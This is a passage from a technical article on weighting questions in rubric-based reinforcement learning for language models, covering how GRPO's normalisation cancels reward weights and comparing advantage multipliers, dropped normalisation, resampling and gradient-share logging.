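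Correcting the weights takes the standard deviations and correlations of real scores, so an examiner can only do it after the exam or with last year's results. A designer training a model on a rubric gets new values at every step. In the drug example, where 15 of 16 rollouts state the safe dose, that criterion needs a weight of 3.6 instead of 3 to supply half the variance. If 63 of 64 rollouts stated it, the weight would have to be 7. The required weight grows without limit as failures become rarer, and OCRia-1's designers chose not to normalise their penalties because of the same problem. When one criterion should take priority over another, a conditional reward like the one tested with GDPO is often safer than an ever larger weight.

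### More questions instead of more points

*How to Assign Item Weights* (Linacre and Wright, 1995) compares weighting an item with repeating it. The paper is for users of the Rasch model, which treats every answer as separate evidence of ability. In its example, an exam has 100 multiple-choice items and one essay marked out of 10, and the exam board wants the essay to count ten times as heavily.

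One solution is to enter each essay mark ten times. The software then treats one answer as ten independent ones and reports standard errors that are too small, so Linacre and Wright advise enlarging them by about 75%. Another is to weight each multiple-choice item by 0.55 and the essay by 5.50. This preserves the ten-to-one ratio and keeps the maximum score at 110 instead of 200, so the standard errors stay roughly right. Linacre and Wright consider this the simplest method to run. They think the easiest method to understand is to estimate two abilities for each candidate and let the board decide which combinations pass.

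A new question adds evidence, unlike a copy of an existing question or a heavier weight on it. If items correlate at 0.3, only 30% of the variance in one item reflects what they all measure. Multiplying that item's score by five leaves the share at 30%, whereas totalling five different items raises it to 68%. A designer who cares about dangerous doses can write more questions about them. This also avoids showing the model the same few examples too often, which probably caused the losses in some of the translation experiments.

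### Keeping a question weight in the update

GRPO cancels a weight applied to the reward when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The designer can multiply the advantage by the weight after the division, drop the division, or sample valuable questions more often. The table compares these options for 50 questions worth 2 marks each with a pass rate of 75%, 30 worth 5 marks each with a pass rate of 50%, and 20 worth 10 marks each with a pass rate of 10%. The comparison assumes large groups and gradient directions D of equal length.

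| Method | 2-mark questions | 5-mark questions | 10-mark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all marks | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| GRPO, marks in the reward | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| GRPO, marks multiply the advantage | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| GRPO, marks set the sampling rate | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| No division, marks in the reward | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| Marks in the reward, p(1 − p) divided out | 22% | 33% | 44% |

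The best method depends on the designer's goal. Dropping the division makes the average update follow the gradient of the exam total, so no further correction is needed if the designer only wants the most marks. Dividing out p(1 − p) suits a designer who wants each question's influence on the update to match its marks, however often the model already gets it right.

Matrenok and colleagues ran into the cancellation while pursuing another goal, which was to raise the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They proved that, under a KL penalty, the best policy for this goal is also the best policy for ordinary training with each question's reward multiplied by

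$$a = k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

where p* is the question's pass rate under that best policy. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a question with a p* of 10% and 0.5 for one with a p* of 50%.

Standard GRPO cancels this multiplier like any other. Matrenok and colleagues derive two fixes, applying it after the division or leaving the division out, but they don't test either one with right-or-wrong rewards. They tested the multiplier in A\*PO, which trains on one new answer per question and therefore has no group to normalise. On the AIME 2026 maths competition, training with k above 1 usually produced a smaller gain in single-attempt success, but better results when the model had many attempts. Reward multipliers can evidently redirect training when nothing removes them, though these depend on difficulty, not importance.

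The programming experiments did use GRPO, with a reward that depends on the fraction of tests passed. In these experiments, the method transforms the reward nonlinearly instead of multiplying it, so some gaps between rollouts change more than others. Dividing by the standard deviation can't undo these uneven changes, and training with k above 1 had a similar effect to the one in maths.

Dropping the division can lower accuracy. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths three times with the division and three times without it. GRPO, which keeps the division, finished 2.1 points higher on the easier problems and 2.9 points higher on the harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training questions, the two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other.

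For graded rewards, though, it may be better not to divide by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved the quality and variety of answers when the scores came from a noisy reward model, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the reward for an item is the share of 40 people who chose it. If a group has only one hit, that hit gets the same advantage whether one person chose the item or all 40 did.

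With right-or-wrong rewards and eight rollouts, the division has a much smaller effect. It can change the relative weight of two informative groups by a factor of at most 1.51, while the designer's marks may differ by a factor of five. Multiplying the advantage by the marks after the division therefore preserves them and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged.

### Sampling a question five times as often

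Suppose each update uses one question, either A or B, and A should have five times the weight. The designer can draw them equally often and multiply A's update by 5, or draw A five times as often as B. The average updates are

$$\tfrac12\,(5g_A) + \tfrac12\,g_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\left(\tfrac56\,g_A + \tfrac16\,g_B\right)$$

and both equal 2.5g_A + 0.5g_B. (The factor of 3 puts the two schemes on the same scale, and the learning rate can absorb it.)

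Multiplication and sampling differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose g_A and g_B have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplication produces updates of length 5 half the time and length 1 otherwise, while sampling always produces updates of length 3. The average squared distance from the mean update is 6.5 with multiplication and 2.5 with sampling. Sampling loses this advantage if B's squared gradient is more than five times A's, because it triples B's large gradient, which multiplication leaves unchanged. The least noisy scheme draws each question with probability proportional to its weight times the typical length of its gradient.

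*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the choice between the two methods can change which solution training reaches. In its example, a single parameter can settle at 1, the better solution, or at −1. Data that favour 1 should have 60% of the influence but make up only 10% of the sample, so reweighting multiplies their updates by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that began right next to the better solution jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while a resampled run that began further away stayed near the better solution. Resampling also did better in the paper's experiments on regression, classification and a reinforcement learning task. The example uses plain gradient descent on one data point at a time, so larger batches and gradient clipping should make the problem milder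 for language models.

GRPO cannot cancel the extra draws because it normalises each group separately, so five groups still add five updates to the total. The extra groups also contain fresh rollouts, whereas multiplying by five counts the same eight rollouts five times.

Ge and colleagues built a method called IS-GRPO on sampling, though they sample by the spread of the rewards and not by value. The method draws each question in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) and then applies GRPO's usual update, which has the same factor. The two factors multiply to p(1 − p), so the average update follows the gradient of plain accuracy. A designer could draw questions in proportion to v√(p(1 − p)) instead, and the average update would then follow the gradient of the exam total:

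$$v\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;D = v\,p(1-p)\,D$$

Nobody knows the true pass rates, so IS-GRPO keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation for each question. The estimate starts at 0.5, and each new group of eight rollouts updates it with a weight of 0.1. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its 256 training questions, averaged over three late checkpoints and three runs.

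| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IS-GRPO | 87.1% |
| No division | 86.1% |
| GRPO | 85.9% |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 85.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs, so IS-GRPO's lead of 1.2 points over GRPO is about 2.4 times its standard error. The result is encouraging for three runs, but the comparison covers only questions the model trained on.

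IS-GRPO also led the undivided version by 3.5 points after 50 steps. Ge and colleagues link this early lead to the method no longer drawing questions that the model has solved. Their update rule makes this doubtful. With 16 questions per step, the average question has been drawn about three times by then, and three unanimous groups lower the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.36. The method would still draw a solved question almost three quarters as often as one with a 50% pass rate.

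Sampling can also be overused. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) compared sampling questions in proportion to 1/p with splitting that weight, which meant sampling in proportion to 1/√p and multiplying the update by another 1/√p. The average reward per question was similar, but pure sampling used so many rollouts on hard questions that easier ones got too few. A designer who wants a weight of five could split it the same way, drawing the question √5 times as often and multiplying its update by √5. In the example with A and B, the noise would be 3.4, much closer to the figure for pure sampling than to the one for pure multiplication.

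### When every rollout fails

Dividing out p(1 − p) makes the realised weight match the intended one exactly only in very large groups. In a group of eight rollouts with a pass rate of 0.05, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Every advantage is then zero, so rescaling the advantages has no effect.

| Pass rate | Chance that all eight rollouts fail | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one success |
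|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 25% | 10% | 11 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |

In the batch of 100 questions, dividing out the observed p(1 − p) in groups of eight would give the 10-mark questions 32% of the update instead of 44%, because 43% of their groups contain no correct answer. A larger multiplier on the remaining groups could restore the average but would make the updates noisier. At a pass rate of 5%, it would have to be about 3, so each group would produce either no update or one about three times the intended size.

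Extra sampling is more useful here. If a question has a 5% pass rate, five groups of eight samples have an 87% chance of including at least one correct answer, compared with 34% for a single group. At a 1% pass rate, five groups still contain no correct answer two thirds of the time, and the designer probably needs easier versions of the question.

The downward updates that Heckel and colleagues used get some signal from groups with no correct answer, as does a method they cite that accounts for the model's confidence in each mistake. But such updates contain no example of a correct answer.

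### What to log during training

The shares in the table of methods assume that D has the same length for every question, which is often far from true. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on several tasks, sampling each task equally often. The squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for the MATH problems. In a mix of three maths tasks, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, which makes the gradient up to 5.7 times as long.

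The average size of the advantages is the usual shortcut for estimating gradient length. Wu and colleagues found that it tracks gradient length within a task but not between tasks, so the weights could look balanced in a log of advantages while one task dominates the update. To detect this, the designer has to log the gradients themselves.

A practical way is to sort the questions into value bands, such as 1 to 3 marks, 4 to 7 marks and 8 or more. If g_b is the part of the batch gradient that comes from band b, and g is the whole gradient, the band's share of the update is

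$$\text{share}_b = \frac{g_b \cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to one. They are calculated with the exam formula for effective weight, using gradients in place of scores. As in an exam, a band's share can be negative, here when its gradient opposes the rest. Training code already sums gradients over the batch, so saving a subtotal for each band mainly takes extra memory, and measuring every 50 or 100 steps is probably enough. Under Adam, the designer should first divide each gradient by √u, as the optimiser does.

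Random noise also lengthens a gradient, which inflates its band's share. The designer can avoid this by computing g_b from half of the rollout groups and g from the other half, because independent noise averages out of their product. The shares are then rescaled to add up to one.

The log should record each band's intended and realised shares of the update, its pass rate on held-out questions, and the proportion of its groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The pass rate matters because a large share doesn't guarantee much learning. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. When they sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, the average score fell in five of six comparisons. A clear gain in the valuable band could still come from difficulty, and only the difficulty-matched shuffle can rule that out.

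If the 8-mark band should have 40% of the update but gets 15%, the proportion of mixed groups helps to find the cause. If most of the band's groups are mixed, the weight has probably cancelled or the band's gradients are small, and a multiplier after normalisation can correct either problem. If most of the groups fail completely, the designer should run more rollouts on those questions or add easier ones on the same subject.
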